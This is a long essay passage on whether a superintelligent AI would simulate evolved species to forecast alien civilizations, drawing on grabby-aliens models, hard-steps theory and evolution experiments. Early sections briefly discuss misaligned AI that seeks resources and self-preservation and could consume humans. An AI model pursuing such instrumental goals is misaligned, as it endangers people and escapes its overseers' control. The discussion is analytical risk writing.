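# Simulating evolved species to predict alien civilizations and their superintelligences

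## The proposal and the argument behind it

Simulating evolved species is a proposed way for a very capable AI to learn about alien civilizations before it meets any. The AI would run computer models of how intelligent life arises, forms societies and builds AIs of its own, and would treat the results as a sample of the civilizations it might encounter. Humans, or species much like them, would be part of that sample. It is an open question whether a superintelligence, even one that cared nothing for humans, would do this. Nobody has built such an AI or found an alien civilization, so the literature consists of arguments, mostly in forum posts and talks, with a few in academic papers.

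A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers wanted it to have. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, points out that mere indifference to human values could make a powerful AI a threat to human survival. The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which could use every atom within reach to make them, including the atoms in people.

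Such an AI could still have an instrumental motive to study aliens, meaning that it would want the knowledge as a means to some other goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, explain that extra resources help with nearly any set of goals, and that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if it keeps itself operating. Knowledge of rivals is plausibly useful in the same way. For example, a paperclip maximizer with plans for distant galaxies would have to deal with any aliens who got there first, even if it had no other interest in them.

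A simulation is a computer model that works out, step by step, how a system develops from given starting conditions. Weather forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often it rains. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that programmers can already simulate vast numbers of interacting agents, and thinks it reasonable to expect that simulated agents will one day think and feel much as people do. Philosophers have mostly discussed "ancestor simulations", in which an advanced civilization re-creates its own evolutionary past. In this proposal, an AI (the forecasting AI) would instead simulate evolved species, meaning species that natural selection produced, as stand-ins for unknown alien civilizations. A history run is one such simulation, which follows a species until it dies out, stagnates or builds an AI.

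Two similar motives are easy to confuse with forecasting. An AI might collect information about humans to sell to aliens, but it would not need to learn anything from that information itself. It might also study humans out of curiosity, but only if curiosity were one of its final goals. The forecasting motive could arise even in an AI that valued knowledge only for its uses.

### How the idea developed

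The idea appeared twice in 2012. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, claimed in a reply to *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments* that many superintelligences would run historical simulations to understand the aliens they might encounter. In *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Jaan Tallinn (2012) imagined superintelligences simulating one another's origins.

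In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues asked what kind of simulation humanity most probably inhabits, if it inhabits one. According to a forum summary of the article, their answer is a "Fermi simulation", which aliens run to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of anyone else. Alexey Turchin also used the idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, a plea to AIs to spare humans. Proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) reported his suggestion that an AI could use humans in such simulations, which would give it a reason to preserve them.

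Jim Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) argued that people should study alien values now. The fullest statement of the simulation proposal is Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality* (2025), which describes a paperclip maximizer that runs a vast number of simulated histories, from biology to superintelligence. On 4 July 2025 they followed it with *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the supposed simulator. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (12 March 2026), which links to Buhler's case, compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, an aspiring science with nothing to experiment on. The comparison fits this whole literature, because fourteen years of discussion have refined the argument but added no observations of aliens or superintelligences.

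### The argument in five premises

Miller and Turchin want to show that humans now live inside one of these simulations. That conclusion needs an extra assumption about how to count observers, and an AI could have excellent reasons to run such simulations even if no human being alive today is in one. The narrower claim, that a superintelligence would run them, rests on five premises:

1. Other civilizations exist, and what they do will matter to the forecasting AI.
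2. Those civilizations are evolved species or descend from evolved species.
3. A species' origins are evidence about what it, and the AIs it builds, will value and do.
4. Simulating those origins adds evidence that cheaper kinds of study do not.
5. The gain from that evidence exceeds the cost of getting it.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a probability of about 0.33.

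An AI that will never meet another civilization has little use for such a forecast. Miller and Turchin concede that the expansion of the universe and the rarity of intelligent life might lead the AI to calculate that it will almost certainly never encounter another superintelligence. If meetings do happen, the outcome could depend heavily on the other side's aims. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, observe that visiting extraterrestrials would almost certainly be far more advanced than humans, so the human future would depend entirely on their goals. A superintelligence would be less helpless than humans, but it might still be unable to overrule the other side. An estimate of how many civilizations the AI will meet, and when, would test the premise that such meetings will happen.

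Any alien intelligence the AI meets will probably be a machine. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, discusses the astronomer Martin Rees's argument that alien intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological, because an observer is unlikely to catch organic intelligence if it is only a brief interlude before machines take over. But machines need builders, and a chain of machines that build machines should trace back to a species that nobody designed. This weak form of the premise is hard to deny, but it implies little about the machines themselves. One reader of *Our Reality* compared the method to studying human psychology by looking at the single-celled organisms humans would evolve from, and thought that weapons and advanced game theory would be better preparation. The comparison is a strong objection if AIs rewrite themselves until no trace of their makers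 is left. Predicting an AI from the species that built it therefore requires estimating how much of that species' influence survives.

Miller and Turchin argue that the space of possible evolved minds is far smaller than the space of possible superintelligent minds, so they suggest that forecasters start with evolved minds and see which AIs they produce. They also assume that humans are not too unusual among species that develop advanced technology, which would make human history a useful starting point. For the forecasts to be accurate, the simulated species must resemble real ones, which depends on how far evolution repeats itself. The AIs they build must also resemble those of real species, which depends on how species build AIs.

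Miller and Turchin acknowledge that all superintelligences might be predictable to one another because of some convergence in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. That would weaken the case for studying their origins but not eliminate it, because two AIs with different goals can reason about a bargain in exactly the same way and still ask for different things.

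The claim that simulation adds something is, on present evidence, the weakest of the five. A superintelligence could also study biology, economics and its own planet's past, or work from theory alone. Miller and Turchin allow that estimating the distribution of AIs directly might take less computation. One commenter on their essay doubted that humans are clever enough to invent an AI that the simulators have not already seen or thought of. The best reply is a comment on Katja Grace's *Are We So Good to Simulate*. The commenter expects abstract reasoning to supply most of the information that distant parties need to trade, but still expects many simulations, partly because every method yields less the more one relies on it. On that view, the AI has reason to simulate once running one more history would teach it more than spending the same computing time on theory, even if theory is better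 overall. Whether it ever reaches that point depends on which histories it runs and in how much detail.

Miller and Turchin say the forecast would help the AI decide how much of its resources to put into military capacity. It would also let superintelligences that had inferred each other's values avoid destructive conflicts and begin beneficial trade even before they met. When a reader asked how often a civilization able to run such a simulation would have anything to learn from it, the answer was an assumption that the resources needed are tiny compared with the value of learning about potential enemies and trading partners.

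For an AI with thousands of galaxies at its disposal, the simulations may well take only a tiny share of its resources, but Grace's post shows why that is not enough to justify running them. If resources are finite and there are astronomically many things to do that each take very little, only a few of them will get done. The forecast therefore has to be worth more than the other uses of the same computers. Its worth is what decision theorists call the value of information, the expected benefit of learning something before making a decision. To weigh that value against the computing required, one needs to know how detailed the simulations must be and how the AI would use the forecast in bargaining.

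None of the premises requires the AI to be misaligned. A commenter on *Our Reality* objected to its focus on paperclip maximizers for this reason, since an aligned AI about to expand into space would also want to predict its neighbours accurately. But an aligned AI might have scruples about creating simulated people who suffer, and its designers might have steered it away from the subject. *Distant SIs*, a page of advice on AI design, recommends doing so for any AI that its designers do not trust much. An indifferent AI would have no scruples about the simulations, so it is simpler to reason about.

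### What the forecast would contain

A single simulated history, however detailed, describes one civilization that probably exists nowhere. The forecasting AI needs a probability distribution over possible civilizations. This distribution would cover their values, their behaviour (whether they expand, fight or keep agreements) and their bargaining stances (what they demand, what they accept, and what they do if they reach no agreement).

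An invented example shows why a description of the typical alien would be a poor substitute. Suppose the AI carries out 10,000 history runs, and 4,000 of them end with an AI that spreads into space. Of those AIs, 3,400 leave their neighbours in peace and 600 attack. An AI that planned for the typical neighbour, which is peaceful, would build no defences. But each neighbour has a 15 per cent chance of attacking, so an AI with ten neighbours faces a chance of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent, that at least one will attack.

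The calculation assumes that the ten neighbours are independent draws from a distribution, and that the simulations got that distribution right. If every run shares the same mistake about how species evolve, more runs will not correct it, and the figure of 15 per cent will look far more precise than it is.

Knowing which traits go together would also help the AI. Two civilizations may be equally reliable once they have signed an agreement, but if one wants only to keep its home region and the other wants every star it can reach, the AI would need to offer them different terms. A joint distribution captures this by giving the probability of each combination of values, behaviour and stance, and the AI can narrow it as evidence comes in. For example, if the AI detects a civilization spreading unusually fast, it can set aside the simulation runs that ended in slow expansion or none and see what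 the remaining ones have in common.

### Buhler's case for studying alien values

Buhler argues that humans could and should start on a rougher version of this forecast themselves. He starts from the premise that most of what people care about in the future, good or bad, comes in expectation from futures in which humanity develops highly capable AI and settles many other stars. Based on models by Robin Hanson and Tristan Cook, he expects that an expanding humanity would eventually meet "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and keep new civilizations from arising there. If humanity doesn't expand, he expects aliens to colonize this part of the universe instead.

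This raises three questions. One is whether a human-built AI and an alien one would cooperate or fight when they met, and how. Another is whether a region settled by humans would turn out better than one settled by aliens, which affects how much weight to put on preventing human extinction. Buhler also asks whether humanity should focus on something the aliens are likely to neglect. All three answers depend heavily on what the aliens value. For instance, if alien AIs cared more about suffering than the human-built one did, a conflict that caused large-scale suffering would be relatively unlikely.

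As far as Buhler knew in 2023, no one was working on the problem, but he did not attribute this to its difficulty. Thinking about the values of grabby aliens seemed to him no harder than modelling their spread, which Hanson and Cook had already done. He cited his own series of posts, *What values will control the Future?* (2023), as an example of how simple reasoning can narrow the range of possible values. He also pointed to existing research on how aliens might evolve, such as Arik Kershenbaum's *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* and work by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller on the evolutionary psychology of extraterrestrials, although this research has not focused on moral preferences.

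The comparison with models of alien expansion seems too favorable to the proposal. Physics limits how fast any civilization can spread, and an empty-looking sky rules out some combinations of expansion speed and number of civilizations. Values leave much less evidence that a telescope could detect. The existing research suggests that some progress is possible, but we can't tell from it how much.

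A commenter on Buhler's post objected instead that if the meeting is between superintelligences, the one humans build will by definition be better than humans at inferring what aliens are like. The question would then have no practical importance today unless humanity already lies inside an alien sphere of influence. This is a fair point about preparing for the encounter, but it is much less convincing about extinction, because people have to decide how much effort to spend on preventing it before any superintelligence exists to advise them. Even where the objection succeeds, the AI would still have to answer Buhler's question, starting as Hanson and Cook did with how many neighbours to expect.

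## Estimating how many civilizations will be met, and when

Civilizations that spread across many galaxies are in one way easier to count than those that stay home, because they take up space and no two can occupy the same space. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) built the grabby-aliens model on this point, and Buhler relied on the model when he predicted an encounter. In the model, grabby civilizations start at random places, expand at the same constant speed and stop only where they meet each other. Quiet civilizations are those that don't expand, don't last or leave no visible mark. The model's three unknowns are how often grabby civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and a power n that sets how steeply their rate of appearance rises as the universe ages.

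### The hard-steps rule

The power n comes from an argument the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Carter thought that if evolution usually produced intelligent life much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star like the Sun lasts, so intelligence appears on only a few planets, and only by luck. The delay comes from "hard steps", evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Easy steps take a fairly predictable time and hardly affect the odds.

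Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and needs two hard steps, each of which would take 100 billion years on average. Each step alone has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in time. Both must happen in the right order, so the chance is about 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 2, or 1 in 800. On a planet that stays habitable for 10 billion years, the same calculation gives 1 in 200, which is four times as high. With n hard steps and an available time T, the chance grows in proportion to Tⁿ. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by 2³ = 8 when n is 3, and by 2⁶ = 64 when n is 6.

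The rule also means that success usually comes late. Of the planets that complete six hard steps within a given window, only 1 in 64 does so in the first half, and 47 per cent do so in the last tenth. For three hard steps, the figures are 1 in 8 and 27 per cent.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would usually take longer than a lifetime to occur. About 40 per cent of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has about 30 trillion cells in which it can start. The timing of human cancers fits the power law, so the mathematics works where there are hard steps, but this doesn't show whether the evolution of intelligence had any.

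If life on Earth had to pass through hard steps, Earth's history offers a clue to how many. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left over is about as long as the other gaps. Hanson and colleagues put Earth's whole habitable window at about 5.4 billion years, so n hard steps should leave gaps of about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Complex life has roughly 1.1 billion years left on Earth, which gives an n of 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5. They settle on 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The range is wide because two durations from one planet are weak evidence.

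### Why humanity looks early

On a planet that lasted ten times as long as Earth, six hard steps would be a million times more likely to happen in time. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. These are small, dim stars, and if their planets can host life, nearly all advanced life should appear around them in the very distant future. Humans, who arrived 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, would then be extremely early.

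Hanson and colleagues calculated how early humanity arrived relative to other civilizations by combining the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long planets stay habitable. When they assumed that planets could stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity was in the first 1 per cent of arrivals under almost every setting they tried. When they capped habitability at 10 billion years and set n to 6, humanity was still in roughly the first tenth.

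Their explanation is that grabby civilizations impose a deadline on the evolution of others. Suppose that grabby civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years. A species that would have evolved later, on a planet of a small star, never evolves, because another civilization already occupies the planet. The comparison should therefore exclude the long future of small stars. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space, as humans do, must have arisen before the deadline, and among those civilizations our date is ordinary.

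### From three observations to a date of contact

Hanson and colleagues fit each of the three unknowns to an observation. They estimate the power n from the spacing of events on Earth, as above.

To estimate the birth rate, they assume that humans have some chance of founding a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilizations begin. They can then treat the present age of the universe as one random draw from the distribution of starting dates, whether or not humans actually expand. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres, which tells you something about the gravity even if you never jump.

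The estimate of expansion speed relies on the absence of large alien regions in the sky. At a typical starting date in the model, grabby civilizations already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see many of their regions, and most would look much larger than the full Moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, the first light from a region arrives only shortly before the civilization does. Almost any civilization near enough for us to see would then already be here, and we wouldn't exist to look for it. The absence of visible regions is therefore strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and the estimate is more than half the speed of light.

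Once all three unknowns have values, a program can simulate where and when civilizations appear. It places possible starting points at random in space, gives each a date according to the power law, and deletes every one that an earlier civilization would have reached before then. The remaining points are a sample of the civilizations the universe might contain.

From such samples, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. This count includes many small galaxies, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to only about a hundred Milky Ways. At the present density of galaxies, 100,000 would fill a cube about 370 million light-years on a side, and 30 million would fill one about 2.5 billion light-years on a side. Hanson and colleagues expect our descendants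 to meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table shows how the wait varies under two settings of the model.

| Setting | 1% of cases are shorter than | 25% are shorter than | 75% are shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

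These waiting times are for a civilization that expands and meets its neighbour partway. A civilization that did not expand would wait more than twice as long.

### Doubts about the hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that humans came late in Earth's history because the planet was not ready for them sooner. People need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for about the last 9 per cent of its existence. Animals and complex cells also needed oxygen that the early Earth lacked. If each of these evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it, none of them was a hard step.

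The main evidence for hard steps is that the leading candidates, such as the origin of life and the origin of complex cells, each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other instances may have died out without leaving a trace. The first success may also have prevented a second by using up resources or changing the environment. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life began.

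They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They also acknowledge that the rise of oxygen may itself have been lucky, in which case the hard steps would be geological and something like the power law would survive. Telescopes could help settle the matter, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

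In his blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each known step might plausibly have some other explanation. But the power law needs only a few hard steps to hold. According to the 2021 paper, fixed delays such as a wait for oxygen shorten the time available for the hard steps without changing the form of the power law.

The astronomer David Kipping has a simpler explanation for our early date, which Hanson reports in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Kipping suggests that planets of the smallest stars are not habitable at all. The 2021 paper had already argued that making small stars somewhat less hospitable does not remove the puzzle, and that ruling them out almost entirely means assuming that advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for instance, would escape most of the problems that astronomers expect on planets of small stars. This is a reasonable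 answer, but the case for aliens depends heavily on it. By the paper's own figures, if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is in roughly the first tenth of arrivals, which is hardly unlikely enough to need aliens as an explanation.

Researchers also disagree about what our early date would prove. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and found that its results depend on how one reasons from the fact of one's own existence. Hanson and colleagues had in effect reasoned as if we were random members of the set of all observers, and inferred that there are grabby civilizations in our future. Cook could not reproduce that inference. Hanson called Cook's analysis careful and replied to it in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Because competent researchers got different answers from the same model, a forecasting AI should not treat the existence of neighbours as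 settled.

If the critics of hard steps are right, however, civilizations evolve more easily and there are more of them, which makes it harder to explain why none has reached Earth. Either almost none of them expand, or they expand in a way we have failed to notice.

### The chance that nobody is there

The AI might also have no neighbours. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how easily people underestimate that chance. In its example, the probability that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average value, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then practically nil. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty.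 The average of 100 is misleading because a minority of very crowded galaxies pushes it up.

When they did the same with realistic ranges, they got a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Factoring in that we see no other civilizations raises these figures to 53–99.6 per cent for the galaxy and 39–85 per cent for the observable universe. The top of each range assumes that civilizations tend to settle whole galaxies, so their absence here is strong evidence that we are alone.

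Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which reflects ignorance rather than measurement. A superintelligence might greatly reduce that ignorance by studying chemistry. If so, it should do this before it simulates any histories, since a simulated history that starts with life already in place can't help estimate how often life begins.

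These figures do not flatly contradict the grabby-aliens model, because the two start from different evidence. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's early appearance as a sign that other civilizations exist. If they are right, we should lower our estimate of the chance that the universe is empty, but nothing else in their model rules out an empty universe.

### Expansion without hard steps or visible borders

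*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a model that avoids the assumptions Kipping had criticized. It extends an old argument by Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who reasoned that self-copying probes could cross the galaxy many times over in the time available, so the absence of probes here suggests that nobody in the galaxy ever launched any. Kipping applies this argument to the whole universe. In his model, every galaxy has the same small chance per billion years of launching a wave of expansion. The wave spreads at a fixed speed, and no new observers arise where it has passed. The model does not require hard steps or visible waves.

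The fraction of galaxies that the waves have reached is f = 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed of the waves and the date of the earliest launches. Suppose launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have reached half of all galaxies by today if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. A tenfold increase in the launch rate raises the fraction reached from half to 99.9 per cent.

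Launches must therefore be very rare, or we would probably not be here. This gives the forecasting AI an upper limit on the number of neighbours but no lower limit, because a universe where nobody has ever launched anything fits the model equally well.

Kipping gets a lower bound only by adding the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. A higher launch rate means that more civilizations arise but also leaves less room for them, and the number of observers is greatest when about 63 per cent of the universe is full. This is not far from the 40 to 50 per cent of Hanson and colleagues, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the figure comes mostly from the self-indication assumption. Kipping points out that the rival rule, reasoning as if you were a random observer, gives little reason to prefer any fraction over another.

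An expanding civilization might also be hard to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that civilizations run by capable AI would send out small machines carrying archives, instruments and genetic material, mainly as insurance against disaster at home. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect within a day. At that speed it would cross the galaxy in about ten million years. The machines would use little power and leave planets with life alone, so our not seeing any expanding civilizations would be weaker evidence that there are none.

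Ivliev's proposal raises two problems for the grabby-aliens model. If the frontiers are invisible, we can no longer infer how fast they move from the fact that we don't see any. Hanson and colleagues concede this and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders. The second problem seems at least as serious. Machines that leave living planets alone do not stop new species from evolving, so their expansion sets no deadline for a species to appear and cannot explain why humanity is early.

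Ivliev doubts that any old civilization of this kind arose within reach of the Solar System, since nobody has found its machines here. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) argue that the lack of known probes doesn't show that aliens are absent, because systematic searches have barely begun. A superintelligence could search the Moon and the asteroids thoroughly, and it would have good reason to do so early, because finding a probe in the Solar System would bring the first encounter forward by hundreds of millions of years.

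### What the forecasting AI should plan for

If the grabby-aliens model is roughly right, the AI will eventually have neighbours on every side. We can estimate how many by treating the civilizations' origins as points scattered at random in three-dimensional space and assigning each point the region closest to it. Each region then borders between 15 and 16 others on average. Grabby civilizations start at different dates, so the early, large ones would have more neighbours than that and the late, small ones fewer, and the expansion of the universe may put some permanently out of reach. Ten or twenty is a sensible figure to plan with. An AI that gave even odds to this picture and to an empty universe would expect about eight neighbours on average, but it should plan for the two cases separately because eight is unlikely in either.

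The neighbours the AI met would also be unrepresentative, since civilizations that want to expand fast take up most of the space. It would find quiet civilizations mainly as ruins. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if n is 6, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1, the average grabby territory would contain the remains of about 1,000 quiet civilizations. Erosion would have destroyed most of what they left on living planets, but anything that survived on airless moons would give the AI real evidence about evolved species to check its simulations against.

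This is one reason to delay the forecast. Another is that the AI's computers and theories would presumably improve. Contact is probably hundreds of millions of years away, so waiting a million years would use less than 1 per cent of that time. The AI might also see other civilizations before they arrive. If a civilization started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, its light would arrive a billion years before it did (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about ten million years, still ample time for a forecast.

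A forecast made at home is hard to deliver in time, because the first meeting happens at the frontier and the message has to catch up with probes that are still moving away. If the probes travel at speed s and meet someone after time t, the last useful message must leave home by t(1 − s/c), where c is the speed of light. For a meeting after 500 million years, the AI has 250 million years to make the forecast if the probes travel at half the speed of light, 50 million at 90 per cent, and 5 million at 99 per cent. The probes could instead make the forecast themselves on the way. But probes travelling in different directions could not consult one another, and they might reach different conclusions and make incompatible offers to the same neighbour.

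The AI must make some choices even earlier, before it launches its probes. It must decide whether they will accept new instructions later, how they will tell genuine messages from forged ones, and what they will do by default when they meet another civilization. It must also decide whether they will alter stars in ways that others can see, because it cannot undo the signal once the light has left. Any commitment meant to bind the probes permanently, such as a promise never to enter occupied space, must also be in place before launch. A poor guess about the neighbours at this stage could affect probes in every part of the frontier.

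The AI could delay the launch to improve its guess, but its neighbours would take more territory in the meantime. If both sides expand at the same speed and would have met after 500 million years, a 1,000-year delay would lose the AI about three in every million galaxies it would otherwise have held. That is less than one galaxy for a territory of 100,000 galaxies, and about 90 for a territory of 30 million. A short period of study before launch is therefore worthwhile if it would improve the guess much, which depends on how closely evolution elsewhere resembles evolution on Earth.

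## Finding out how far evolution repeats itself

How much the forecasting AI can learn from Earth depends on how often evolution would lead to the same result if it started again. If intelligent species nearly always end up with similar societies and values, the AI could learn most of what it needs from theory and the one known example. If the result depends on accidents, Earth's history is one sample from a wide range of outcomes, and the AI would need many history runs to find out how wide that range is.

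The number of runs the AI needs depends on how rare the outcomes are. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the AI needs 5 runs if it happens half the time, 59 if it happens one time in 20, and about 3,000 if it happens one time in 1,000. Estimating an outcome's frequency accurately takes many more runs.

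### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the question famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life to a distant point and letting it run again, and he doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens*. Biologists call the sensitivity of evolution's outcome to past events historical contingency. In their review *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, every replay starts from the same conditions, and only chance events such as mutations differ. In the other, a small change at the start grows into a large one. Alien life would differ from life on Earth in both ways, because it would start under different conditions and then undergo different chance events.

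Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite lesson from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Eyes have evolved at least 40 times. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times in the order of mammals that includes cats and dogs, and again in South American marsupials. Conway Morris thinks that each problem an environment poses has only a few good solutions, so different lineages arrive at the same ones whatever their past. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) extends the argument to other planets. Bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of microbial life, separately evolved a rotating tail for swimming, and members of both adapted in similar ways to extreme heat and salt. He therefore suggests that microbes on distant worlds may be unexpectedly predictable too.

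Lists of convergences are hard to weigh because nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Blount and colleagues note that one could just as easily list features that evolved only once, and they name elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins, the group that includes humans. They also point to New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. Its animals, including flightless parrots, giant eagles and a bat that lives partly on the ground, looked like no other fauna on Earth.

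Part of the disagreement is about how much detail to use when comparing species. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs, both dig grubs out of dead wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. A biologist could count them as a convergence because they feed in the same way, or as a failure to converge because their anatomy differs. The forecasting AI needs to predict behaviour, such as whether its neighbours keep agreements, and can do without knowing their anatomy.

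### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have since done so on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 initially identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample of each. Frozen *E. coli* can be revived years later, so researchers can restart evolution from any sample.

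After more than 65,000 generations, the populations had evolved similarly in most respects. All grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor, and most had reached similar levels of fitness. Their mutations often affected the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. But populations that did equally well in their usual flasks could differ considerably when grown on other foods.

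One population also evolved the ability to eat citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. The liquid contains a little glucose, the bacteria's usual food, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. The citrate was there only because Lenski used a standard recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had added it for other reasons. After more than 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to live on it, and their numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations has done the same, even after another 20 years, according to Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

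Either the ability came from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations had made it more likely. Blount and colleagues tested this by restarting the population from samples frozen at 16 points in its history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* puts the number of cells tested at 40 trillion, which yielded only a handful of citrate-eaters. All of these came from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later, so at least one preparatory mutation had probably arisen by then.

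*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helped explain why the ability to eat citrate took so long to evolve. The ability would have been slightly useful at the beginning, but bacteria that had become much better at eating glucose would have crowded out any citrate-eaters. Adaptation to glucose then made the ability harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, when competition had eased enough for weak citrate-eaters to survive and improve.

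A researcher who stopped at generation 30,000 would have seen 12 populations moving in the same direction and might have concluded that the experiment was highly repeatable. A simulation might never have produced citrate-eaters, because its designer could easily have left out citrate, which the bacteria couldn't eat at first. One success in 12 is also a poor estimate of the odds, because it is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. The frequency also depends on the conditions. Other researchers have obtained more citrate-eaters, but only through prolonged and intense selection for that ability.

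### What distant relatives have in common

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species and found a similar mixture. Populations that evolve under the same conditions usually change in the same general direction. They differ least in overall fitness, more in particular traits, and most in their genes.

Selection can also erase earlier differences. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used them to found 36 new populations on another sugar, maltose. The new populations began with very different levels of fitness, but after 1,000 generations their fitness was nearly equal.

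However, the survey suggests that this works less well the longer populations have been apart. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* tested old and recent differences together, using four wild strains of *E. coli* and three versions of each with a single beneficial mutation added. The 16 strains evolved for 2,000 generations in four environments, with three populations of each strain per environment. Both kinds of difference affected how fitness evolved, but only the recent ones, the added mutations, did so in a predictable pattern.

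This makes it harder to generalize from Earth to other planets. Close relatives converge partly because they inherited the same genes and ways of building a body, and aliens would have inherited neither. Conway Morris's microbes are better evidence than most because bacteria and archaea separated so long ago, but even they share a genetic code and much of their basic chemistry.

An evolutionary change that depends on an earlier one can still be predictable, if nearly every population undergoes the earlier one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations evolved in very similar ways, even though many mutations were useful only to bacteria that already had certain others.

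### Evolution in software

Researchers can replay evolution far more often in software and record every step. In the program Avida, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself. Programs earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations, and harder operations earned more. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match.

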